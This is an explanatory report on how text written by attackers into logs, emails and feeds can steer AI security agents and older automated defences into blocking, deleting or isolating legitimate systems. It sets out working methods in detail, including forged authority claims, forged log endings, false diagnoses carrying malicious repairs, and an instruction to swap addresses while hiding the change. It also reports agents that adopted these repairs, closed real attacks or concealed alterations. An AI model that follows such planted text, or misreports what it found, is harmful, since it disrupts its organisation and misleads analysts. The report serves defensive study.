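# Malicious inputs that make many AI security agents block, isolate or delete at once

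## What do AI security agents read, and what can they do on their own?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks and respond to them. The systems record logs, measurements and traces of their own activity, known as telemetry. Software sifts the telemetry and raises alerts for analysts to work through, but there are far too many. *LanG* (Abdennebi, Kara and colleagues, 2026) reports that a modern SOC receives tens of thousands of alerts a day, the great majority of them false alarms or trivial.

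Vendors now sell security agents, language-model systems that investigate alerts and can call tools, including some that change the network. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on AI use in general. In its survey of 444 practitioners for the SANS Institute, a security training body, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow.

Attackers can write much of what a security agent reads, so an attacker may try to make the agent block, isolate or delete something its organisation needs. Because agents at many organisations read some of the same material, one crafted item might trigger the same harmful action at many of them at once. Whether that could happen depends first on what reaches the agents and what they are allowed to do without asking a person.

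### One alert, from log line to response

Suppose someone has bought an employee's stolen password and is trying it, among a few hundred guesses, on a company's login server. For each attempt, the server logs the time, the caller's network address, the username entered and whether the login worked. Other software forwards these log entries to a central store called a SIEM (security information and event management). A rule in the SIEM matches a long run of failures followed by a success and raises an alert. Each laptop and server also runs endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which detects malicious activity on the machine and can quarantine files or disconnect the machine from the network. Among Crowley's respondents, the most common triggers for a response were endpoint alerts (86%), SIEM alerts (78%) and reports from users (77%).

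Google's Triage and Investigation Agent, for example, starts on its own once a customer has opted in, according to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*. By default it waits five minutes after an alert so that late events can arrive, then takes about a minute on average. It first checks the alert for signs that the activity is harmless, and stops there if the risk looks low. Otherwise it searches the company's logs, works out which program launched which on the affected machine, and interprets the command lines. It also looks up indicators, which are machine-readable signs of an attack such as an address, a domain or a file fingerprint, in Google Threat Intelligence and in VirusTotal, a service to which anyone can submit suspicious files. It uses the results to guide further searches. It then gives the analyst a verdict (true or false positive), a confidence level, an explanation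 and suggested next steps.

AI security agents read emails and threat reports as well as logs. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent starts when an employee reports a message as phishing, and Microsoft says it needs permission to read email content. Threat reports arrive through threat-intelligence feeds, which deliver indicators and reports from a common source to many organisations. Four in five of Crowley's respondents use threat intelligence in their operations.

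In the stolen-password case, the agent might find the caller's address on a feed and a phishing email in the employee's inbox from the same morning. The next step is a containment action, which is meant to stop the attack by disabling the account, blocking the address or domain, isolating the laptop, or deleting a file. Containment can also start before the investigation is finished. In Microsoft's illustration of a credential theft, built-in defences lock the account and isolate the device within seconds, and the AI agent begins investigating at the same time.

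### Text that outsiders write

A company's own server writes its log, but some of the text in it is copied from what strangers sent. The username in a failed login is whatever the person trying to log in typed. A web server records the address a visitor requested and the browser identifier, a short text giving the browser's name and version, and the visitor chooses both. The sender of an email writes its subject and body and names its attachments. Whoever makes a file can fill in its title, author and description. None of this requires breaking into the company's systems.

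Provenance, the record of where data came from and who could have written it, differs from field to field within one log line. Google Cloud lists logs from OpenSSH (a common remote-login program), web-proxy and firewall logs, and Office 365 records among the sources its agent investigates by default, but does not mark which fields outsiders fill in.

Security agents need to read these fields because they contain the evidence. The attempted usernames distinguish an employee who has forgotten a password from a stranger trying a list of names. The requested web address often contains the exploit. An agent that could not read an email could hardly judge whether it was phishing. If agents skipped part of a record, attackers would soon learn to put their traces there.

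This creates an old problem in computer security called the confused deputy, in which a program with legitimate powers uses them on behalf of someone who has none. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production*, an article on a survey of AI agents in IT operations, applied the term to agents whose decisions depend on tickets, chat transcripts and log entries. An attacker who can influence those texts doesn't need to break into the agent. Attackers can exploit this in two main ways, which call for different defences.

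Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in data that a language model will read, so that the model follows them. For example, an attacker might attempt a login and enter, in the username field, an instruction for any model that reads the log to block the company's own mail server.

False evidence is attacker-made data that contains no instructions but makes a harmful action look like the right one. Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a student paper for the SANS Institute, tested the idea on Microsoft Defender, a security suite that can contain attacks automatically. Enriquez built a small corporate network with 18 user accounts and imitated an intruder working by hand across several of them, until Defender's confidence that an attack was under way passed its threshold for action. Defender then disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's,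 and nobody could get into the domain, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). Microsoft declined to comment on the paper and advised customers to keep the feature on.

That was one laboratory network, and the imitated intruder was already inside it, which is much harder to arrange than a failed login. But the data contained no instructions for Defender, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would have found none. The software that Enriquez tricked was also not a language-model agent. False evidence works on any defence that acts on what it observes, including human analysts, whereas an injected instruction works only on a reader that may obey it.

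### What the products do without asking

Large vendors still mostly have separate products for containing attacks automatically and for reading free text, though their marketing tends to blur the distinction.

Automatic attack disruption, the Defender feature in Enriquez's test, is the clearest case of the first sort. It combines signals from machines, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, identifies the assets that the attacker controls, and acts on them without approval. According to Microsoft's documentation, it can disable a user's account or only block the account's use on protected machines. It can also make other machines refuse all traffic with a suspicious device. In preview, it can isolate the device itself for a limited time, keeping only its link to security services, and block malicious addresses. Microsoft recommends full automation, but attack disruption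 needs no manual approval even at the "Semi" setting. Customers can exempt particular users, devices and addresses, though Microsoft discourages this, and they can undo any action afterwards.

These actions are driven by purpose-built detectors, including decision trees, neural networks and small language models, rather than by an agent that reads a log and reasons about it. Microsoft reports confidence of 99% or higher in containment actions, meaning the detectors' precision on real production data. That figure is useful for ordinary traffic but much less informative about an attacker who manufactures the signals. Even on ordinary traffic, an error rate of 1% would mean roughly 680 mistaken disruptions a month, since Microsoft counts about 68,000 disrupted attacks in that time.

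Microsoft's triage agent, by contrast, reads free text and has little power to act. When it judges an alert to be a false alarm, it closes the alert without asking anyone. This could let a real attack through but cannot take a server offline. When it judges the threat to be real, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. Microsoft promises on its product page to contain breaches without "waiting for human approval", which is true of attack disruption but not of the triage agent.

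CrowdStrike, another large vendor, similarly describes its product as acting "at machine speed" in the headline of *Charlotte AI*. The FAQ on the same page states that Charlotte AI takes no automated response actions by default, and that its prebuilt agents only produce information, summaries and recommendations until an authorised person configures them to do more. Customers can choose the level of autonomy for each workflow, up to fully autonomous execution.

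Google's published design is more cautious about containment. Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* describes an "autonomous" SOC in which agents gather evidence and deliver verdicts, but a human makes the final decision. Automated containment was still in preview in June 2026, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*. In that design, agents do the reasoning, and fixed playbooks (response procedures written in advance) keep high-impact actions under an analyst's control. Google had not specified which containment steps need approval.

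The separation between reading and acting is narrowing, though. In November 2026 Microsoft announced vulnerability shielding, which temporarily restricts machines that have an unpatched flaw. Microsoft's *defender news* describes it as an AI-based capability that reasons over the latest threat intelligence and the customer's own environment. The preventive version needs a person's approval. The other version, which is in preview but on by default, cuts network access and tightens permissions without approval once attack disruption has identified an attack in progress. Because many organisations use the same threat intelligence, this version comes closer than any other feature described here to a shared text feeding into an unapproved action. However, it acts only after Defender has found an attack, and Microsoft designed the controls to spare established business traffic.

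How many customers have gone beyond the defaults? The surveys give a range:

- Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, reports that 39% use AI for automated incident response, but only 7% of those with AI in place call their deployment fully autonomous. The survey had 536 respondents, by the count in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026).
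- In Darktrace's *Chapter 3*, part of a 2026 survey by a vendor of AI security tools, 14% let AI take some remediation actions independently, 70% require human approval, and 13% allow recommendations only.
- Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, another vendor's survey, has 57% requiring a person to review every AI verdict before an alert closes.

The 39% figure for "automated incident response" may include cases where a person clicks to approve the action. The other two answers suggest that about one SOC in ten lets AI act alone. Both could be too low, because respondents may not count features that are on by default, such as attack disruption, as AI acting independently. They could also overstate the number of language-model agents with real power, because none of the questions distinguishes these agents from older automation. Whatever the true share, only 37% of Bromiley's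 respondents are confident in AI decisions on incident response that no human has checked, and about two-thirds say that an AI security tool misled their team at least once in the past year.

### Three ways for security software to cause an outage

Software that can cut off a machine can also stop an organisation from working, even without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers. Such an update causes widespread damage because every customer receives the same code. But the vendor wrote that code, could have tested it on a few machines first, and can withdraw it.

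An isolated local error is much smaller than the same error made by many agents at once. A security agent at one company might mistake an administrator's unusual script for an intrusion and isolate the payroll server. The result would be a self-inflicted denial of service, an outage that an organisation's own defences cause by acting on its legitimate systems. Taking containment actions too readily, including against legitimate targets, is called over-triggering, and researchers have begun to measure how often language-model agents do it. Even justified containment can confuse an organisation's own staff. Enriquez describes a case from spring 2025 in which an employee typed a password into a phishing site, and Defender disabled the account and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts mistook these restrictions for an attacker spreading through the network and called in the security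 leadership.

A shared malicious input is a harmful item, written by an attacker, that agents at many organisations read in identical or nearly identical form. Even if each agent works as its vendor intended, the agents' mistakes would occur together because they have the same cause. These are called correlated errors, meaning errors that occur together more often than they would if each agent erred independently. The effect could be stronger when organisations use similar tools, and 38% of Crowley's respondents use AI products without customising them.

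The distinction between a faulty update and a shared input is not always clear. A vendor's threat-intelligence feed might list a harmless address as hostile, and every subscriber's defences might block it. This is effectively a faulty update if the vendor made a mistake, but a shared malicious input if an attacker planted the entry, even though the entry came through the vendor's own channel and subscribers would see the same outage in both cases.

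## How were automated defences turned against their owners before language models?

Security software was acting on text from strangers without human approval long before language models could read it. Between 2006 and 2024, researchers repeatedly showed that an outsider could use such software to block or delete the things it protected. In 2014 someone did this to an unknown number of Bitcoin users by making a few tiny payments. All of these attacks used false evidence rather than instructions, but they exploited different weaknesses, and some were much easier to fix than others.

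### Forged lines in a login log

Any server that accepts remote logins constantly receives password guesses from strangers. In the 2000s, administrators could install small free programs that read the server's log, counted the failures from each address and blocked any address that failed too often. Three of these were Fail2ban, BlockHosts and DenyHosts, the last with a claimed user base of more than 6,000. In June 2007 Daniel Cid, who had written the log-analysis program OSSEC, showed that an outsider could make all three block addresses the outsider chose.

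Cid explained in *Log injection* (2007) that the fault lay in how the programs recognised a failed login. For each kind of error message the server wrote, DenyHosts had a pattern of fixed words with a gap for the address, and it accepted one of these patterns anywhere in a line. The server also logged, word for word, whatever a caller sent in place of a proper greeting, so a caller could send text that looked like a different error message and named somebody else's address. The server recorded this text as a bad greeting and added the caller's real address at the end, but DenyHosts matched the forged part and counted a failed login against the address in it. After five such lines, the default limit, it blocked that address. The caller needed no account or password. Fail2ban had the same weakness, and a caller could also attack BlockHosts through the username field of a file-transfer server.

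DenyHosts also did not check that the text it took as the caller's address was an address. The file where it listed blocked callers accepts a wildcard that means everyone. A forged message containing the wildcard shut out all remote logins, even from addresses the administrator had listed as trusted, according to Cid's announcement, *Remote log injection on DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts* (2007).

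The fix for DenyHosts was to add one character, a dollar sign, to the end of the pattern, so that it matched only if the line ended there. The server always added the caller's real address after the quoted text, so a forged message could never end the line, and the corrected pattern ignored it. The Fail2ban and BlockHosts developers issued patches. The DenyHosts developer had not done so when Cid published, but the Linux distributions that packaged the program could make the change themselves. The bug history in Grant's *CVE-2007-4323* shows that Fedora had a corrected package two weeks after Cid's announcement, while users of one older Ubuntu release waited until November.

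Tavis Ormandy (2007), another security researcher, replied on a mailing list the next day that such programs were "simply fundamentally flawed". Ormandy had discussed similar attacks the year before, including one on DenyHosts, and had warned the developers that there were surely more. Ordinary users can usually write their own log entries and make them match any pattern, however strict. Ormandy advised administrators to make sure that nobody had a guessable password and to ignore the password guesses, because blocking nobody removes the risk of blocking the wrong person. For administrators who insisted on blocking, Ormandy recommended at least reading the system's structured record of failed logins instead of the text log, because the structured record keeps the username and the address in separate fields.

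Cid's repair closed the hole Cid had found, but that hole was the second of its kind in DenyHosts within about a year, which supports Ormandy's view that fixing patterns one at a time would not be enough. Ormandy's own remedy is harder to apply elsewhere. Strong passwords make password guessing nearly harmless, so an administrator can ignore it. A SOC has no equivalent safeguard for most of its alerts and has to respond to some of them.

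### Filters that learned from the attacker

People wrote the rules in DenyHosts. In the same period, worms (malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) were spreading too fast for people to write rules against them, so researchers built systems to write the rules automatically. Such a system watched the traffic entering a network, picked out connections that looked like a worm's, and found a sequence of bytes those connections shared, called a signature. The network's filter then dropped any traffic containing that signature.

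An outsider could choose that signature, as Chung and Mok showed in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (2006). They tested a system called Autograph, which classed a machine as suspicious if too many of its attempted connections failed, because worms look for victims by trying many addresses at random. Chung and Mok had two machines behave this way and then send the network pieces of an ordinary request for a web page. Autograph found that the suspicious traffic had these pieces in common and produced signatures that would also match requests from genuine visitors. An attacker could use this to make a single page or a whole website unreachable from outside. In the experiments, one round of sending was very likely to work under any reasonable settings.

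Autograph worked as its designers intended, with no faulty pattern that could be fixed by changing one character. But an attacker could imitate the behaviour it treated as suspicious and choose what the suspicious traffic contained.

Other researchers had suggested safeguards, and Chung and Mok found problems with each. One was to test every new signature against recordings of normal traffic, but this takes a lot of memory and time. One system needed up to ten minutes to produce signatures from a fairly small batch when it had five days of web traffic to compare against, which is slow when a worm is spreading. Chung and Mok (2007) later described two attacks that evade the check when normal traffic has certain common characteristics. A person could review each signature, but this would lose the speed that justified automation, and Chung and Mok expected administrators to switch the system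 off rather than do the reviews.

The remaining suggestion was to have monitors at many sites check each candidate signature for false alarms. Chung and Mok answered that an attacker could defeat this by attacking all the sites in parallel. The same objection applies to security agents that treat agreement among organisations as confirmation. Reports of the same hostile address from ten organisations are strong evidence if each observed it independently, but much weaker evidence if one attacker could have sent all ten the same forged data.

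### Antivirus software that deletes what it guards

Antivirus vendors write signatures too, and send them to every customer. The simplest kind is a short sequence of bytes taken from known malware. The scanner may delete or quarantine any file that contains the sequence, even if the file is harmless.

Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017), in *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, studied how many antivirus signatures an attacker could misuse. They tested the open-source scanner ClamAV and four unnamed commercial products. They took 9,969 malware files that all five detected, altered the files piece by piece, and rescanned them to see which bytes each detection depended on. On average, 38% of the signatures were byte patterns, and 54% were fingerprints of a whole file or a large part of one, which are of little use to such an attacker. When the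 researchers copied the byte patterns into harmless programs, 68% of the patterns still raised an alarm, ranging from 23% for one commercial product to 95% for ClamAV.

They also showed that a stranger could get such a pattern into a victim's files from outside:

- A username in a failed login made ClamAV remove the server's login log, which held the evidence of the password guessing.
- One email was enough to make a commercial scanner quarantine or delete a whole inbox in the Thunderbird mail program.
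- A website could set a cookie whose name made another scanner block the Chrome browser's cookie database, which forced the user to log in to other sites again.

The damage was out of proportion to the input because each program kept data from many sources in one file, and the scanner acted on the whole file. Wressnegger and colleagues suggested storing each sender's data separately, as Apple Mail did with emails, but accepted that this was impractical for a login log.

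Production databases are a more valuable target. In 2022, Or Yair of SafeBreach, a company that sells simulated attacks for testing defences, showed that an ordinary user of a machine could make six of 11 security products delete files of the user's choosing, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Vulnerabilities Allow Researcher to Turn Security Products Into Wipers*. His colleagues Tomer Bar and Shmuel Cohen then wanted to trigger deletions without any access to the machine.

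They trimmed a malware file down to 15 characters that still caused Microsoft Defender to delete an otherwise empty file, according to Bar and Cohen (2023), in *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish*. By trial and error, they also found where in a legitimate file a signature had to sit to have the same effect. A visitor to a website could then register with a malware signature as the username. The website would store the name in its database, and Defender would find the signature there and delete the entire database. The website itself needed no flaw. Bar and Cohen report that this worked on MySQL, MariaDB, PostgreSQL, SQLite and MongoDB, both on Windows with Defender and on Linux with Kaspersky's software. Other products reacted less or not at all:

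| Product | Result |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender | Deleted logs and databases |
| Kaspersky EDR for Linux | Deleted logs and databases, and reacted to the same signature as Defender |
| AVG and Avast | Scanned only certain file types, which left fewer targets |
| Trend Micro | Reacted only to a signature at the very start of a file |
| CrowdStrike Falcon, Palo Alto Cortex XDR, SentinelOne | Did not react, because they used machine learning |

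The last row shows only that this method failed against those products. Enriquez's test of Defender's attack disruption showed that machine-learning detectors have their own weaknesses.

Microsoft needed several attempts to fix the problem. Its first patch, in April 2023, protected MySQL, MariaDB, PostgreSQL and MongoDB databases but left several web-server logs exposed, according to the slides for Bar and Cohen's later talk, *EDR = Erase Data Remotely*. Microsoft classed the remaining problems as a moderate denial of service. Bar and Cohen then found that MySQL databases in an older storage format were still at risk. Microsoft issued a second patch in December 2023. Tenable's *Microsoft Defender Denial of Service Vulnerability* (2023) gives the flaw it addressed a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, or "high".

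The second patch was meant to prevent false alarms by making Defender trust files with two superficial features of the older MySQL format. Bar and Cohen got around it by storing longer records, and their third report, in January 2024, listed all four databases as exposed again. The patch also introduced a way to hide real malware. When Bar and Cohen gave a known malicious script the same two features, Defender no longer detected it.

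Microsoft replied that it had made several improvements and that its approach struck "a good balance" between the risks and what users expect. It also pointed to a setting that stops Defender from acting automatically. Kaspersky released no fix and said the behaviour was not a security vulnerability, though it planned some improvements.

In DenyHosts, a genuine error message and a forged one sat in different places on the line, so a stricter pattern could separate them. Here the bytes in the database were identical to those in the malware. A vendor that removed the signature might miss the malware it was written to catch. Wressnegger and colleagues instead recommended checking whether the bytes are in a place where they could do harm, but admitted that this was difficult.

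### A virus signature in the Bitcoin ledger

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker had to send something to each victim separately. Bitcoin provided a way to reach many at once. It records payments in a public ledger, the blockchain, and every computer that runs the full Bitcoin software keeps a copy. Each payment includes a 20-byte address for the recipient, and nothing stops the sender from putting other data there. Money sent to such an address is lost, but the amount can be a tiny fraction of a cent, and the data ends up on all of those computers.

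On 2 April 2014, somebody posted a method for filling Bitcoin addresses with antivirus signatures, along with a list of such addresses covering more than 400 pieces of malware. Somebody used the method a little over a day later. Stevens (2014), in *Stoned Bitcoin*, traced the listed addresses to eight transactions on 3 and 4 April and found them nowhere else in the ledger. One of the signatures belonged to Stoned, a virus from 1987. When Stevens submitted one of the transactions to VirusTotal, 16 scanners flagged it, but only five flagged the whole block of transactions that contained it.

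Early accounts got some of this wrong. The Register's *Bitcoin blockchain allegedly infected by ancient 'Stoned' virus* (2014) described the signature as probably accidental, and Bitcoin Wiki's *DOS/STONED incident* dates it to 15 May, about six weeks too late. Stevens's evidence is much better because it includes the published method and the time of each transaction.

The first complaint reached Bitcoin's developers on 19 April. In *SAV reported bitcoind infected w Silly.218, crashed bitcoind (likely false positive)*, ghost (2014) reported that Symantec's antivirus had removed one of Bitcoin's index files, which crashed the program and corrupted its database. Another user reported the same problem with Norton, and *Bitcoin core causing virus report?* (2014) was a duplicate complaint involving Microsoft Security Essentials. Users had to rebuild the index, which took one of them several hours.

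Softpedia's *There is no risk to the user, just recurring antivirus detection* (2014) described a loop in which the scanner deleted a Bitcoin file and the program downloaded it again. The developers' narrower explanation is probably more reliable. Scanners skipped files larger than about 32 megabytes, and Bitcoin stored the ledger in 128-megabyte files, so by luck only the smaller index files were at risk. None of these reports gives the number of affected machines. One participant in the developers' discussion guessed that at least 50,000 computers held the full ledger, but the signatures could harm only those with a scanner that reacted to them.

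Using different antivirus products should have offered some protection. Wressnegger and colleagues found that only about 5% of the signatures they derived fully overlapped with another vendor's, so a single signature would usually affect only one vendor's customers. The Bitcoin attacker got around this by planting many signatures together, and Bar and Cohen by finding one that worked on both Defender and Kaspersky.

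Customers of the same vendor had almost identical defences. A scanner that looks for exact bytes gives the same answer on every machine with the same signatures and settings, so an attacker can test an input on one copy and know what the others will do. Exact matching also lets the vendor fix every copy with one change to the signature. *A Virus Scare in the Blockchain* (Pick, 2014) reports that Microsoft made such a change within weeks of the complaints on its forum, and that its scanner could still detect the real Stoned virus.

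Microsoft's change did not help users of other scanners, and Bitcoin's developers doubted that dozens of vendors would all respond. They considered telling users to exempt Bitcoin's folder from scanning, but malware could then hide there, and some users could not change the settings on their work computers. They decided instead to scramble the index files with a random key. Each computer needed a different key, because an attacker who knew a shared one could write data that scrambling would turn into a virus signature. One participant in the discussion under ghost's report warned that scrambled data might still match a signature by chance, but accepted that this would spread the damage instead of leaving "every Windows-resident copy of the block chain damaged simultaneously". *Obfuscate database files* (laanwj, 2015) formally proposed the change, and the developers adopted it in October 2015,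 a year and a half after the first complaint.

Neither repair transfers easily to a language-model agent. An attacker can word the same false claim in many ways, so a vendor that blocks one wording still leaves the others. Scrambling Bitcoin's index worked because the scanner didn't need to understand it, but a security agent has to read usernames and emails that an attacker may have written.

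## How does an attacker's text in a log become an order to block or isolate?

DenyHosts could turn a stranger's text into a block in one step, because it blocked whatever address its pattern picked out. With a security agent, the same result takes six steps:

1. A system records the attacker's text.
2. Collection software passes the text on without cutting it short or garbling it.
3. An agent retrieves it.
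4. The text changes the agent's conclusion.
5. The conclusion names the target that the attacker has in mind.
6. The agent calls a tool that blocks, isolates or deletes that target.

If each step worked 80% of the time, the whole chain would work about a quarter of the time. But an attacker can keep sending text with almost no effort and may need to succeed only once. Researchers have tested every step in some form, mostly on agents that repair faults or sort alerts, but the attacker in those tests rarely aimed to trigger containment.

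### Getting the text in front of an agent

The first step, getting text into the log, is the easiest because outsiders write many log fields themselves. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system for luring intruders to fake cloud resources and investigating them, accepts that cloud providers should record this text faithfully, but warns that it then reaches every later reader of the log. Failed requests are especially useful to an attacker, because well-designed software logs the cause of a failure so that engineers can investigate.

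A firewall can block a malicious request and still pass its text to an AI agent through the log. In August 2026 Tenet, a start-up that sells protection against rogue agents, demonstrated an attack of this kind that it calls Ghostjacking. Cloudflare's firewall blocked the request but logged it word for word, and an agent later read the attacker's text in that log, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

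Length limits may protect less than their documentation suggests. *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, from the security company LevelBlue, describes a test of one such limit. A LevelBlue consultant had read that Windows usernames could have at most 20 characters, which would leave little room for an instruction. The consultant attempted a login with 120 characters in the username field and 120 in the domain field, and Windows recorded all 240. Microsoft decided that this did not need an immediate fix.

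Collection is harder to judge from outside, because each organisation's software shortens, splits and re-encodes fields in its own way. *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Seymour of Salesforce at the DEF CON 34 security conference, is the study best placed to measure the losses. Seymour catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive into a production SIEM, then tested whether text in each one reached and steered the agents built on top of it. The abstract lists suppressed detections, decoy investigations, inconclusive analyses and attacker-directed tool calls as possible effects, but gives no rates for them.

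The agent also has to read the record containing the attacker's text. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated an organisation of 200 people, modelled on Google's published designs. Its detectors reduced 422,509 events a day to 85 alerts for a language model, and each alert included at most 25 of the events behind it. A single odd username would almost never reach the model. An attacker can make this more likely by deliberately triggering an alert, which takes little skill because a burst of failed logins or requests triggers many alerts.

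### AIOpsDoom: a false diagnosis with a repair attached

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, contains the fullest test of an attack from outside. AIOps (AI for IT operations) agents diagnose faults in software systems and propose or carry out repairs. They read much the same telemetry as security agents, but they look for broken services.

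In the paper's threat model, the attacker can use the target's public website or programming interface but has no privileged access. The attacker does not know which language model the agent runs on, which inputs end up in the logs, or whether a person approves repairs. The organisation does not expect this kind of attack. The attacker wants the agent to choose a "repair" that leaves the system open to a later break-in.

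Pasquini and colleagues automated the attack in a tool called AIOpsDoom. It first explores the website and lists the places that accept input. It then sends malformed requests with the attacker's text in every field it can change, along with requests for pages that do not exist. The resulting errors put the text into the telemetry and are numerous enough to raise an alert, which starts the agent.

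The attacker's text gives a plausible diagnosis of the errors that the tool has just caused and a repair that fits the diagnosis. For example, the attacker might blame the missing pages on an outdated web server and recommend an upgrade from a software source they control.

The researchers attacked three demonstration applications: SocialNet (a social network), AstronomyShop (an online shop) and HotelReservation (a booking system). They used two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, while Flash also supervises its own workflow and can draw on past failures. They tested each design on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with three possible goals for the attacker. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the attack's average success rate across the 180 trials was 90%.

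| What varied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | SocialNet 97%, AstronomyShop 92%, HotelReservation 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Attacker's goal | Return to a version with known flaws 93%, install from a malicious source 88%, weaken a security setting 88% |

HotelReservation was harder to attack because outsiders could influence only one kind of telemetry, a record of requested web addresses. Web addresses replace spaces and much punctuation with codes, which distorted the attacker's text so badly that agents often ignored it. The number of planted records mattered less. AIOpsDoom produced about 22 for every 100 requests to HotelReservation and fewer than six for every 100 to AstronomyShop, yet attacks on AstronomyShop succeeded more often. AstronomyShop's main protection was the large amount of telemetry that outsiders could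 not influence, which made an agent less likely to open a planted record.

In one run against SocialNet, the agent checked network and memory measurements first and read the attacker's text only at its fifth step, when it opened the web server's log. The entry looked broken, and it recommended a repair, which would be out of place in a genuine error message. The agent adopted the recommendation anyway. It also added the server's exact version number, which the attacker had not supplied, so the false diagnosis looked better researched than it was. Pasquini and colleagues worry that such details would help a false diagnosis get past a human reviewer.

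A trial counted as a success if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. The agent did not have to carry out the repair, so the 90% success rate measures only harmful proposals. Another language model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 cases they checked by hand. The attack also worked without an alert, succeeding in 11 of 15 runs when the combination of agent and model that was hardest to attack inspected the three applications on a schedule.

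### Why commands failed and false evidence worked

Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard injection phrases, such as telling the model to disregard its instructions or to play a character without rules. They attached a malicious repair to each phrase and delivered it with the same tool. They ran each phrase three times on the combination that was easiest for the attacker (SocialNet, ReAct and GPT-4o). Every attempt failed. The agent recognised the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures in 54% of the runs, and ignored it in 43%.

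The delivery and the kind of repair were the same as in the main attack, so the difference must come from the words around the repair. Model developers train their models to resist well-known injection phrases, which probably explains much of the failure. The agent would also have to abandon its task to obey a command, whereas acting on a false diagnosis seems to complete the task, and the errors that the diagnosis is supposed to explain do appear in the telemetry.

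Filters that look for injected instructions had the same blind spot. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of the AIOpsDoom texts. DataSentinel, a research detector, flagged 15%. (Pasquini and colleagues had more success with their own defence, AIOpsShield, which replaces outsider-written fields with neutral labels.)

AIOpsDoom's text describes a fault and also recommends a repair, so it is not purely false evidence. Enriquez's imitated intruder gave Defender no recommendation. Evidence and instruction are not clearly separate in practice, because a sentence in a log that proposes a fix can work as either.

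Newer models show the same pattern at lower rates. In November 2026 Canale had two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4, decide which alerts to close. Adding fixed, command-like phrases to the attacker's fields made Flash-Lite close one genuine attack and Gemini 4 none. Canale then had another model write the text and revise it after each verdict. Of the attacks that Flash-Lite had not already closed on its own, it closed 22% at the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17%, about four cases out of 24, at the first attempt and no more within four attempts. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different. The texts that worked were cover stories, such as a claim that the engineering team had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent fix.

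### Forged authority and forged endings

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested whether text added to logs could make a security analyst's AI assistant overlook attacks. The assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, read synthetic log entries and either classified an entry, summarised it or recommended a response. Each test used 200 entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing or attempts to run commands on a server. In each of those 120, the researchers added their text to one field written by an outsider.

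The researchers compared four kinds of text. Blunt commands told the model to ignore its instructions. Forged authority claimed that someone senior in the SOC had already approved the entry. Forged structure imitated the end of the log, then added a final verdict of "benign". The fourth kind was a command disguised as encoded data. Combining each kind with three tasks and four defence settings gave 48 conditions.

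Blunt commands never worked in classification but had some effect on the other tasks, succeeding in at most 15% of summaries. Fake encoded text never worked. Forged authority made an undefended classifier label 68% of attacks as benign, and forged structure succeeded in 96% of summaries by an undefended model.

| Defence setting | Forged authority in classification | Forged structure in summaries | Average over all texts and tasks |
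|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Marked fields, with suspicious phrases removed | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Marked fields, with answers limited to fixed forms | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

The averages make the defences look better than they are because they include the blunt commands and the fake encoding, which hardly worked even without a defence and which an attacker would avoid. Limiting the answers the model could give produced the lowest average attack success rate, but forged authority still succeeded in a third of classifications, about twice as often as when the fields were only marked. Pandey and Bhujang point out that this limit applies after the model has read the forged text, so it restricts how the model can express a wrong conclusion but doesn't prevent one.

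Summaries were the most vulnerable because they can mislead by leaving something out. When forged structure succeeded without defences, the summaries omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. None explicitly labelled the attack benign, so a monitor that searched for the word "benign" would have missed almost all of them.

An agent's explanations may not help a reviewer much either. For *The Weight of Evidence*, another DEF CON 34 poster, Wilson of Microsoft built a triage agent and altered a single piece of evidence in each trial. Wilson reports that one attacker-controlled field can change the verdict while the agent's reasoning stays coherent.

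Pandey and Bhujang's log entries had not passed through a real collection system, which could have truncated the added text. Their assistant could not call tools. Every added text was meant to hide an attack, but an attacker who wants an unnecessary block needs the assistant to mistake harmless activity for an attack.

### How a block could land on the payroll computer

LevelBlue reports three smaller tests that show how the wrong target could get into a conclusion. In each test, the consultant asked a different unnamed model to summarize one log entry. The entries came from a web server, a remote-login program and a Windows machine. Each entry had a field written by an outsider, which contained an instruction to replace the true source address with another and not mention the change. All three models followed the instruction.

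These plain commands worked, so models do not ignore all commands. Unlike the stock phrases that failed against AIOps agents, they required a small change to the work the model was already doing. The blog post shows one success for each entry but no failure rate. The tests date from August 2025.

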